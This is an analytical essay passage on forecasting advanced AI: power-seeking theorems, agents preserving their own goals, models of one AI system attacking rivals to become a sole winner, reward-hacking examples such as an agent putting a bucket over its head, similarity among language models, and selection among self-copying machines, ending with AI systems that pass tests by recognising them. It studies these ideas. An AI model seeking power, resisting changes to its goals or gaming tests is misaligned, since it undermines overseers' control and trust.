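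The definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal, however. Turner and colleagues describe a case where one route keeps three outcomes within reach and another keeps only two, giving powers of 3/4 and 2/3. The more powerful route is a detour for most goals, and is the best first move only a third of the time. The theorems also assume optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. A later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies, which are rarely optimal.

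### How strong the tendency is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks how much an analyst could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. He assumes that every possible history of the world has the same expected value to her, that its actual value is equally likely to be above or below that, and that knowing how much she values one history doesn't help predict how much she values the others. He calls an option convergent if she is more likely to choose it than she would be by picking at random. Among 100 options, random picking would select each 1% of the time, so an option she would choose only 3% of the time is convergent.

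Gallow finds a bias towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. Today's prize is unlikely to be her favourite, so she will probably wait, just as the agent in the branch example will probably go right.

He also finds that Sia will often keep her desires. Suppose she will receive prize a if she changes them, but can choose between a and b if she doesn't. She may care about the change itself, so there are three outcomes to value: changing and getting a, staying the same and getting a, and staying the same and getting b. If the three values come from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that she most values an outcome in which she stays the same.

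Rational agents are also biased towards acts with predictable results. An act that might lead to many outcomes has an expected value close to the average, so it is seldom the best available. The effect can be small, as in Gallow's illustration with three acts, where the chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. A preference for having more choices later can even be dangerous. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette. If she settles on a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, and her desires are random, she is much more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option.

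Gallow showed that any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. A reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, replied that this is compatible with instrumental convergence. In the branch example, "go left to A" and "go right to B" are equally likely to be better, but right is the best first move three times in four. In a world with a million steps, nearly all the best plans might begin by improving technology, even if no plan had an advantage over any other. Gallow had already granted that more plans would begin this way, but thought such plans might also leave more to chance, and did not know which bias would be stronger. The reader is right that first moves can be predictable when whole plans are not. But neither calculated the odds for a realistic decision, so the size of the tendency remains unknown.

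### Which goals to count

The odds also depend on how an analyst divides up the outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that agents will tend to go there.

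In the branch example, if ten dreams replace A, the agent's favourite outcome is on the left 10 times in 13. A sensible agent would probably regard the ten dreams as much the same, and if they always have equal values, the chance falls back to one in four. But then the analyst has to ask whether B, C and D are much the same too. If those three always have equal values, the chance of going right drops from 75% to 50%. Another reader of Gallow's draft made the general point that similar worlds should have similar values. Neither independent draws nor Gallow's random desires allow for this.

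Thorstad also objects that counting rearrangements of an agent's values ignores how likely each one is. He uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of these preferences favour a crime, but he is not law-abiding by luck, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made those other values unlikely. He argues that the same may be true of an AI system with reasonably good training.

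Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power only if we have no other information, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The reader who raised the point about similar worlds thinks the only distribution over goals that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual training produces. If so, an analyst needs evidence about how agents come by their goals, and the method was meant to work without that evidence.

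Defenders can answer that designers often fail. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests, having come to pursue the means as an end. An agent that had always needed money or energy might likewise come to want them for their own sake, even when they no longer served its original goal.

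Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that training on a wide range of situations should make such errors rarer. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. The exchange is evidence that a language model can recognise an absurd reading of its instructions. It is much weaker evidence about what means such a system would use during a long task, because GPT-4o only had to answer a question about an obvious atrocity.

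### Whether the means are worth the price

An agent may not pursue resources even if they would help it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, building better technology first would delay the delivery.

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. For example, he wants to be paid every month but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, an analyst has to show that the agents' other values would be too weak to prevent it.

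The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it makes no sense to say that an action promotes a goal without saying which alternative it is being compared with. For example, almost whatever a person wants, they are more likely to get it by eating other people than by eating poison. This is no reason to fear them, because they will rarely have to choose between the two.

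Sharadin applies this to resources. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than none would promote almost any goal, but agents could easily avoid that choice if they could get a moderate amount, and a basic income would be enough for that. It would be dangerous for agents to acquire an extreme amount rather than a moderate one, but many goals give them no reason to. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

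Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips suggests a reply to Sharadin's objection. An agent that can never be quite certain it has succeeded can always use more resources to check, so a moderate amount is never exactly as good as an extreme one. But the benefit of each further check soon becomes tiny. Bostrom says the agent would continue only while it had nothing better to do, so a small drawback, or a slight concern for anyone in the way, could stop it. The objection is therefore strong for goals that an agent can nearly complete, but much weaker for goals such as computing digits of pi, where doubling the energy might always produce more digits.

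### From one agent to a society

Limited goals do less to prevent scarcity in a society than they do for a single agent, because a few insatiable members are enough to cause it. Suppose 1,000 agents share 100,000 units of energy, and 990 of them want only 10 units each, or 9,900 in total. If the other ten are insatiable, each wants all of the remaining 90,100 units, and perhaps the 9,900 as well. An analyst could then be fairly confident that energy would be in demand without knowing how the agents would respond.

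The theorems do not answer that question, because they describe one agent and treat all others as part of its surroundings. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking power disempowers others. Gallow points out that other agents may force Sia to make more decisions, so a world without them could offer her fewer choices. Agents that all want resources might trade, fight, merge or leave one another alone, depending on facts that instrumental convergence does not cover.

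What rational agents do depends partly on what each already has. Suppose a task takes one unit of energy and one hour of computing. One agent has 100 units and 20 hours, and the other has 20 units and 100 hours. Alone, each can do 20 tasks. If they swap 40 units for 40 hours, each can do 60. They want the same resources, but both gain from trading because they hold them in different proportions. However, an agent strong enough to seize everything easily could do 120 tasks by itself.

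Whether agents fight depends partly on what they believe about each other. In the earlier energy example, fighting destroyed 10 of the 100 units, and both agents knew that one had an 80% chance of winning, so they could find a peaceful split that suited both. If each instead believes that it has the 80% chance, each expects 0.8 × 90 = 72 units from a fight, and no division of 100 units gives both that much. If the same two agents are so far apart that sending weapons or goods would use more energy than the sender could gain, neither has a reason to attack or trade.

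Merging depends on whether agents can verify each other's goals. Suppose two agents have 50 units of resources each and spend 15 guarding against the other, which leaves each with 35 for its own project. A single successor that cared equally about both projects would need no guards and could spend 50 on each. Both goals would be better served, so each agent has a reason to agree if it can check that the successor will divide its efforts equally. This is true even though the argument for stable goals seems to rule out an agent letting itself be replaced by one that only half shares its goal.

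Any peaceful arrangement also has to last. A stronger agent might accept 80 units today, spend them on weapons and take the other 20 next year. A weaker agent that foresees this may do better to fight at once, even though both would prefer a lasting split. Bostrom describes agents that can rewrite themselves to value their promises and prove that they have done so. Such agents could avoid this fight, while equally rational agents with the same goals might not if they had no way to prove such a change.

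## Assuming few agents or few kinds of agent

Bargains, fights and mergers become harder to predict as the number of agents grows. Three agents can form 4 different alliances of two or more members, ten can form 1,013, and twenty can form more than a million. Analysts often simplify the problem by assuming few agents or few kinds of agent. Some assume that a single agent makes every decision that matters. Others allow a large population but sort it into a few types, or use one typical member to represent everyone.

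### One decision-maker

A forecaster who assumes there is a singleton needs to know only what it wants and what it can do, because it has no rivals to bargain with or fight. If a singleton that wanted digits of pi controlled the 100 units of energy in the earlier example, it would use all of them to compute digits.

Bostrom uses "singleton" for very different world orders because any of them could solve global coordination problems, such as ending an arms race. He argues that a species with this ability may develop very differently in the long run from one without it. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, with international institutions now added. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection could help a central power find its challengers, and might make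 its rule permanent. A group with a large enough lead in AI could stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom grants that other technologies, such as cryptography, could make some kinds of singleton harder to form.

The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because colonies became independent and some large states broke up. The trend has also not yet produced a single power with no equals.

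Bostrom's definition is also broad. It covers a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share values, and one in which a moral code has spread because its followers favour one another and outsiders gain by joining. It also covers a superintelligent machine that guarantees security but that the inhabitants hardly notice. Under such a machine, the two agents in the energy example could not rob each other, but they would still have to agree on a split. The simplification works only if the singleton also uses its power to decide most of what happens.

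### Whether one agent would win

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define the "polarity problem" as estimating how likely a single winner is if at least one strategic, power-seeking AI system exists. Their basic model has two such systems. Each goes through a takeoff, which ends once it is freely pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. The leader then prepares an attack that would permanently disempower the laggard, and the laggard prepares a defence that would keep it safe.

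Three lengths of time decide the result. AT is the time the leader needs to plan and carry out its attack, DT is the time the laggard needs for its defence, and LT is the lag between the start of the first takeoff and the start of the second. The leader ends up alone if and only if

AT < LT + DT

Suppose an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 6, but the laggard starts 7 days late. Its defence is ready on day 13, three days after the attack. With a lag of 3 days, the defence would have been ready on day 9 and both systems would have survived. The length of the takeoff makes no difference because the model assumes it is the same for both systems.

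An analyst who doesn't know these times can assign probabilities to them. A single winner is nearly certain if the lag is about 60 days, an attack takes about 6 and a defence takes about 3, give or take a few days each. The chance falls to 0.3% if the lag is about 15 days and an attack takes about 30. The model can therefore give almost any probability, depending on the estimates.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally, from cybersecurity, that attacks would be quicker than defences. If a system has ten equally findable flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker will use. If the defender finds nine, the attacker's chance of success drops from 90% to 10%. So attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but defenders may have it when both invest a lot. The lag is also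 uncertain, but it should be shorter when many projects are competing and longer if abilities improve in unpredictable jumps.

In the basic model, the leader attacks automatically. In a more elaborate version, it compares the value of attacking with the value of leaving its rival alone. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 40. It should attack if its chance of success is above one in three. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to 0, it needs a chance above 60%, and if failure would be no worse than peace, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that leaders would usually attack unless failure carried a heavy penalty. A laggard would nearly always defend itself, since the alternative might be permanent defeat.

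The prediction changes more when an agent doesn't know whether it is ahead. In the first example, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the laggard has at most a 50% chance of winning by attacking, because an attack by the laggard would come too late. If it prepares an attack instead of a defence, its rival may also strike first.

Adding agents lowers the chance of a single winner further, so assuming two agents for simplicity makes a world with one agent look more likely. Under one set of beliefs, in which the lag is months and attacks and defences take days, the two-agent model puts the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. If the leader has a 92% chance against each rival and the results are independent, it would defeat all of five rivals 66% of the time and all of ten 43% of the time. Dividing its resources among many attacks would lower these figures. The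 weaker agents might also join forces against it, as *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) suggests.

The model also rules out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by arguing that a laggard has no reason to make concessions for peace to a leader that could accept them and attack anyway. This argument works only for agents that cannot prove they will keep a promise.

### Sorting unknown agents into types

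An agent's best move depends on what the other agents want, what they believe it wants, what they believe it believes, and so on without end. The economist John Harsanyi found a way to stop this regress in his three-part paper *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967–68). He imagined that chance deals each player a type, and that every player knows the odds of each type but sees only its own. Not knowing what another player wants is then like not knowing what cards that player holds, which game theorists already knew how to analyse.

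Suppose a settlement expects a newcomer and has to decide whether to arm itself. Weapons cost 10 and a robbery costs 50. The settlers believe that 30% of newcomers rob anyone who is unarmed and that the rest are harmless. Staying unarmed then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 50 = 15, so paying 10 for weapons is better. The settlers only need to know how common each type is to make this choice, even if they can't tell which type is coming.

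Now suppose that 15% of newcomers, whom the settlers had counted as harmless, would attack the settlers only if they were armed. These newcomers might see weapons as a sign of a coming attack and try to strike first. If their attack also does 50 in damage, the expected cost of arming is 10 + 0.15 × 50 = 17.5, while the expected cost of staying unarmed is still 15. Staying unarmed is now the better choice, even though the settlers were right about the price of weapons, the damage from robbery and the number of robbers.

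With these costs, arming is worthwhile only if the share of newcomers who rob the unarmed exceeds the share who attack the armed by more than 20 percentage points. An analyst who has thought of both types can therefore give useful advice without knowing either share exactly. But leaving a type out gives it a probability of zero, which no evidence can correct, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. The analyst could set aside some probability for types that nobody has thought of, but could not calculate how those types would react to weapons.

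Harsanyi's method works best when the odds can be estimated from records, as when an insurer sorts drivers by risk. It also usually assumes that all the players agree on those odds before they learn their own types. People who have dealt with one another for centuries might roughly agree, but agents that had never met would have no obvious reason to.

### Trade between types of values

Analysts can also use types to reason about values alone. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask whether society could reach a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value it could, if only a minority aimed for it. They doubt that nearly everyone would come to share the same values, since even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They therefore consider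 whether the minority could get what it wants through trade. Tomasik (2013) had argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

There are too many possible moral views to consider one at a time, so Moorhouse and MacAskill sort them by a few features. One is whether value has an upper limit. Some people might be almost fully satisfied by a good society in the Milky Way, while others would want to fill every galaxy they could reach. These two groups can make an excellent deal if the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes everything else.

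Trade achieves much less between views that are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources produce twice the value. If one agent wants digits of pi and another wants digits of the square root of two, they can split 100 units of energy equally, but each gets half of what it would have had with all 100. They can do better only if some activity serves both goals. A group that values bliss and one that values wisdom, for example, might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. Similar values do not guarantee such an overlap, and two people who want to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

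Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat them. Carrying out even a few threats could be disastrous on views that give bad things more weight than good ones. If a unit of resources spent on harm counts 100 times as much as a unit spent on good, spending 1% of all resources on harm cancels out the good done with the other 99%.

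The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusions about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future. These conclusions depend on which kind of moral view is correct and on whether agents carry out a small but meaningful number of threats.

| The correct moral view | With some executed threats | With threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Has a ceiling on net value, and bads do not weigh heavily | Likely | Likely |
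| Has a ceiling on net value, and bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Has a ceiling on goods, and totals bads separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Is linear, and bads do not weigh heavily | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Is linear, and bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Doubtful |

If the correct view is linear, much depends on how many resources its supporters start with. Moorhouse and MacAskill are only partly convinced by the argument that altruists would control most of the spending in a very rich society because people would run out of things to buy for themselves. Selfish desires can be linear too, as when someone wants ever more copies of themselves or collects galaxies. Billionaires already have more than they can easily spend, yet they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

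MacAskill had put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and then lower it slightly to between 5% and 10%.

Sorting moral views by their features is useful because the conclusions also apply to views that nobody has described yet. But the table classifies only the correct view, and the result also depends on the other agents bargaining. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have. Two such agents cannot both get what they want, however much there is to share, so a society with many of them would gain much less from trade than one would expect from the table.

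The number of agents also affects whether anyone holds a rare but correct view. If one person in 1,000 holds it, ten rulers chosen at random have about a 1% chance of including one, so the view would usually have nobody to trade on its behalf. A random group of 10,000 people would almost certainly include several. For this reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentrated power as an obstacle to reaching a great future through trade.

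### One agent standing for all

Economists sometimes model a whole population as one "representative agent" who owns the average amount and makes the average choice. This makes large models much easier to solve. It is also exactly right in the special case where everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way, because total spending then does not depend on who has the money.

The economist Alan Kirman attacked the practice of modelling a group as a single representative individual in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). He argued that we have no good reason to expect a group of rational people to behave like one rational person, and that even if they did, their representative might respond differently from the group when a policy changed. He also described cases in which the representative prefers one situation to another although every person it represents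 has the opposite preference.

The earlier example of 1,000 agents sharing 100,000 units of energy shows how averages mislead. The average agent uses 100 units, although 990 of the agents want only 10. If the supply doubled, the average agent would use 200 units, but those 990 agents would use no more than before.

In the example of two agents swapping energy for computing time, the average agent has 60 units of energy and 60 hours of computing time and can do 60 tasks. The real agents can match that only by trading. A model with only the average agent has no trade in it, so it cannot show what happens when trade breaks down, which forecasters often want to know.

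People who ask what "the AI" will want treat all AI systems as one agent. Whether this shortcut is harmless depends on how much the systems differ.

### Whether advanced AI systems would be alike

Kirman's objection would be much weaker if the agents were near-copies. Hanson expects copies of about 1,000 people to do most of the work in an emulation economy, and some AI safety researchers expect even less variety among AI systems. Training a leading system costs far more than running a copy, so most organisations would rather rent an existing one than build their own. A government that refused to depend on a foreign system might still build its own in nearly the same way, because a new method would risk an expensive failed training run. Developers would also use each generation of systems to build the next, which could pass on the same flaws.

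Others reply that this is a reason to expect systems to share a design, but not to share goals. Developers adapt a general system to particular jobs by fine-tuning it, or training it further on selected examples. A system fine-tuned to write software might end up with different goals from one fine-tuned to negotiate contracts. Those who expect uniformity answer that fine-tuning mostly changes which task a capable system does, without changing its ultimate goals. Whether the systems would be alike depends on how deeply fine-tuning changes them, and on whether "alike" refers to their design, abilities or values.

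Whether several AI powers would be safer than one depends partly on how independent their values are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single winner would then have only a 10% chance of sharing them, whereas about 10% of a large population almost certainly would. They tentatively conclude that several powers would be safer, because even a minority could defend human interests. But a large population is almost certain to contain that minority only if the systems' values are largely independent. If all the systems inherit their values from one ancestor, there is a 10% chance that they all share human values and a 90% chance that none of them do, the same odds as with a single winner.

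### How similar today's models are

Researchers have measured how alike language models are by comparing their mistakes. Shared wrong answers are better evidence of likeness than shared right ones, which any two accurate models will have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

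Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs. This suggests that models may become less varied as they improve, even if the number of developers does not fall.

Random guessing is a low standard, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same wrong answers. The results show that models' errors are far from independent, but not that models are more alike than people are.

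An analyst who counts 15 AI models as 15 independent judges can badly overestimate how reliable they are together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%. The best model scored 90.5% alone. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

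Shared judgements also affect the people whom models assess. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Part of the gap may be legitimate, since all the firms had the same job description and some applicants may have been unsuitable. But an applicant whom the models underrate is unlikely to do better at another firm.

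In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared answers to 100 open-ended requests, taking 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. They used a program that converts texts into lists of numbers and scores their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers appeared to form two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

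Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the similarity. Answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original set of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison with unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

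The reanalysis also casts doubt on the division of metaphors into two groups, but not on the lack of variety. Answers compared time to a river in 80.5% of the new sample and 90.2% of the answers from 43 of the original models. Weaving accounted for only 3.3% of the original answers, and the rest used many rarer images. One very common answer with many rare exceptions gives a forecaster more reason to assume a single type than two groups of similar size would. It is also a reason to check whether the exceptions matter, since the type that reversed the advice about weapons made up only 15% of newcomers.

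Neither study of open-ended answers compared models with people, who have also described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

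Instructions can reduce the repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to answer as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Models that look like one type under a plain request may therefore behave more like several types when users give them different roles.

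These measurements mostly concern beliefs and style, but a forecaster also needs to know what the members of a society want. Suppose a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same AI system to negotiate the price of a house. The copies may overestimate the house's value by the same amount and describe it in the same phrases, while one tries to lower the price and the other to raise it. A forecaster could treat them as one type when predicting their mistakes, but would need two types to predict the price.

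## Predicting which agents competition would leave

A forecaster who cannot find out what agents want can still try to predict which of them will last and multiply. Economists and biologists call this process selection, and predicting it requires knowing what helps an agent survive but not what motivates it.

### Survival without motives

The economist Armen Alchian made this argument about firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms can't choose whatever will earn them the most, as economists usually assumed they did, when they can't foresee the results of their actions. But whatever their owners intend, firms that lose money go out of business and profitable ones survive. A surviving firm need not have earned as much as possible, because it only had to do better than its actual competitors.

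Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they have picked at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. Someone who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be once the travellers on the other roads have run out of fuel, without knowing anything about the travellers. If the petrol stations move to another road, so will the traffic, even though no traveller changes course.

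Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose two firms each take in $1,040 a day. One employs ten workers and spends $400 on machinery, while the other employs five and spends $700. At a daily wage of $50, both make a profit. If the wage rises to $65, the first firm's costs reach $1,050 and it eventually closes, while the second firm's costs reach only $1,025. The average firm now employs fewer workers, even though both owners might truthfully have told a survey that they never adjust their workforce when wages change. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume firms maximise profits with full knowledge of technology and prices. Alchian's argument lets economists keep some of those models' predictions without accepting that assumption.

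Alchian described two limits of this method. First, how common a behaviour becomes depends on whether anyone tries it, as well as on whether it survives. If no traveller picks the road with petrol, all the traffic stops. Second, survivors may just be lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, so a firm's long life is weak evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started.

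### How a small advantage grows

Suppose two types of agent both earn 10% on their resources each period. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its income on things it values, so it grows by only 9%. The faster type starts with 0.1% of all resources, or 1 unit for every 999 that the slower type has. Each period multiplies that ratio by 1.10/1.09, so the two types draw level after n periods, where

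(1.10/1.09)ⁿ = 999, which gives n = ln 999 / ln(1.10/1.09) ≈ 756

After another 756 periods, the slower type has 0.1%. If it had spent a hundredth of its income instead of a tenth, the faster type would have needed about 7,600 periods to reach half.

The slower type never loses resources in this example. By period 756 it has about 2 × 10²⁸ times its starting resources. If resources meant matter, and the two types started with the mass of the Earth, they would by then need roughly all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Growth might therefore stop long before selection was complete. After that, the faster type could gain only by taking resources from others or by using what was available more efficiently.

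### Bostrom's two futures

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) uses this kind of reasoning to challenge the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good. Bostrom describes bad outcomes that he considers possible, and argues that life's long record of progress is poor evidence against them. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone able to look back on its history would live on a planet where it had survived.

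In his first scenario, emulations learn to connect parts of their minds to parts of other people's. Instead of using its own skills, an emulation can rent specialised modules to do arithmetic, put its thoughts into words and make decisions about its life. Emulations that insist on doing these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually there may be no complete minds left. Such a society could be rich and technically advanced but contain nobody who is conscious and able to enjoy it.

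In the second scenario the workers remain conscious but do only drudgery, such as improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. People enjoy jokes, games, music and friendship because enjoying them helped their ancestors, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that this enjoyment will be useful to their successors.

People today do not try to have as many descendants as possible, partly because evolution has not yet adapted them to modern conditions. A man with that goal would donate to every sperm bank he could, but few men do. Human reproduction is also slow, whereas emulations could multiply until they earned only enough to subsist, as in Hanson's em economy.

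Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that art and play would survive as displays of quality, like a peacock's tail. Many natural displays serve to attract mates, which emulations would not need because they reproduce by copying. Agents might also have more efficient ways to prove their merits, just as lenders today look at bank statements rather than wristwatches. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the feasts at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

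Besides selection, both scenarios require a claim about which kind of mind is most productive. Bostrom grants that this could turn out to be a mind much like ours, for example because an arithmetic module might work well only with the language module it grew up with. Hanson and Alexander have a similar dispute over whether competition would strip ems of their human traits. A forecaster who asks which agents would last doesn't have to guess what they want, but does have to know what works best in an economy that nobody has seen.

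### Racing between the stars

Physics may supply that knowledge in some cases. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, tried to predict how civilisations would behave while spreading through space. In his model, colonists send ships to "oases" such as stars, where each ship starts a colony that grows and sends out more ships. Hanson assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that an empty oasis belongs to whoever arrives first. After enough time, the colonists at the frontier will be the descendants of those who moved fastest, whatever the first colonists wanted.

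Let x be the distance from one colony to the next and T the time between their foundings, including the time a colony spends growing before it launches seeds. The frontier moves at a speed of x/T. Let G be the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey. Colonists at the frontier must then follow the strategy that

maximises x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Suppose one seed in 1,000 survives the journey. A colony that waits until it can launch 2,000 seeds will have two successors on average. A rival that launches earlier, with 1,000 seeds, will have only one, but its descendants will pull ahead. Colonies at the frontier therefore have just one surviving successor each on average, and the loss of seeds in flight cancels out all the growth at the oases. Colonists who used much of their resources for anything besides the next launch would fall behind.

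Hanson derives detailed predictions from this, including that colonists would devote much of their resources to making their seeds tougher. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that these predictions apply only after many generations of selection. A civilisation that spread a billion light years in hops of ten would go through 100 million generations, whereas one that sent probes directly to distant galaxies might need only a few. The paper suggests that such long-range settlers might behave differently.

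The model also assumes that nobody controls the race. Hanson writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that our descendants' "personalities" will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict a great deal from selection because genes, animals and tribes coordinate only locally. If our descendants agreed on how to divide the stars before setting out, a forecaster would have to know the terms.

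### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how selection might work among machines that need not want anything. In its model, software determines how each machine's output is divided between goods for people and new machines that run the same software. If a machine produces three units and building its replacement takes one, people get the other two. A small error in the code could then create a machine that puts 1.01 units into new machines. People would get slightly less from machines of this kind, which would multiply slightly faster.

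If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine runs, the market eliminates faulty machines, because their price falls and firms use them less. But Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers have only imperfect signs of how a machine performs, some errors will always persist, however accurate those signs are. As an error becomes smaller, it becomes harder to detect, and the market penalty for it shrinks much faster than the advantage it gives.

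Suppose an error of size ε gives an advantage of ε and brings a penalty of 20ε². An error of 0.1 dies out because its penalty is 0.2, but an error of 0.01 spreads because its penalty is only 0.002. Monitoring a hundred times better would raise the penalty to 2,000ε², which would stop the 0.01 error but not one of 0.0001. Such errors can build on one another, and the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

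The theorem identifies which outcomes are stable but does not imply that the change would be quick. The error of 0.0001 gives machines a net advantage of 0.00008 per generation, so they would need more than 170,000 generations to grow from one in a million to half of the total. This would take about 14,000 years at one generation a month, but only 20 years at one an hour. The model contains only firms and consumers responding to prices, so nobody in it can notice the trend and ban the machines.

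Others doubt that AI systems would evolve in this way. The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, writes that whether we should fear a superintelligent machine depends on whether it evolved through natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. The piece popularises an article he wrote with Simon Friederich, which argues that some evolutionary processes are much less Darwinian than others, especially when someone directs them from above. Dogs, for example, had to please people, while wolves had to fend for themselves. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) retells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who chops an enchanted broom in two and ends up with two of them. Natural selection would make his position worse, because the surviving brooms would be those best at avoiding the axe. AI developers are in a better position as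 long as they decide which systems to copy.

Deliberate choice is only a partial safeguard, however. In Ely and Szentes's model, firms choose their machines deliberately, but faulty ones still spread because the firms can't see exactly what they are buying. A dog breeder can see which puppies bite, but a developer who keeps the AI systems that appear obedient in tests may be selecting either for obedience or for the ability to recognise a test.

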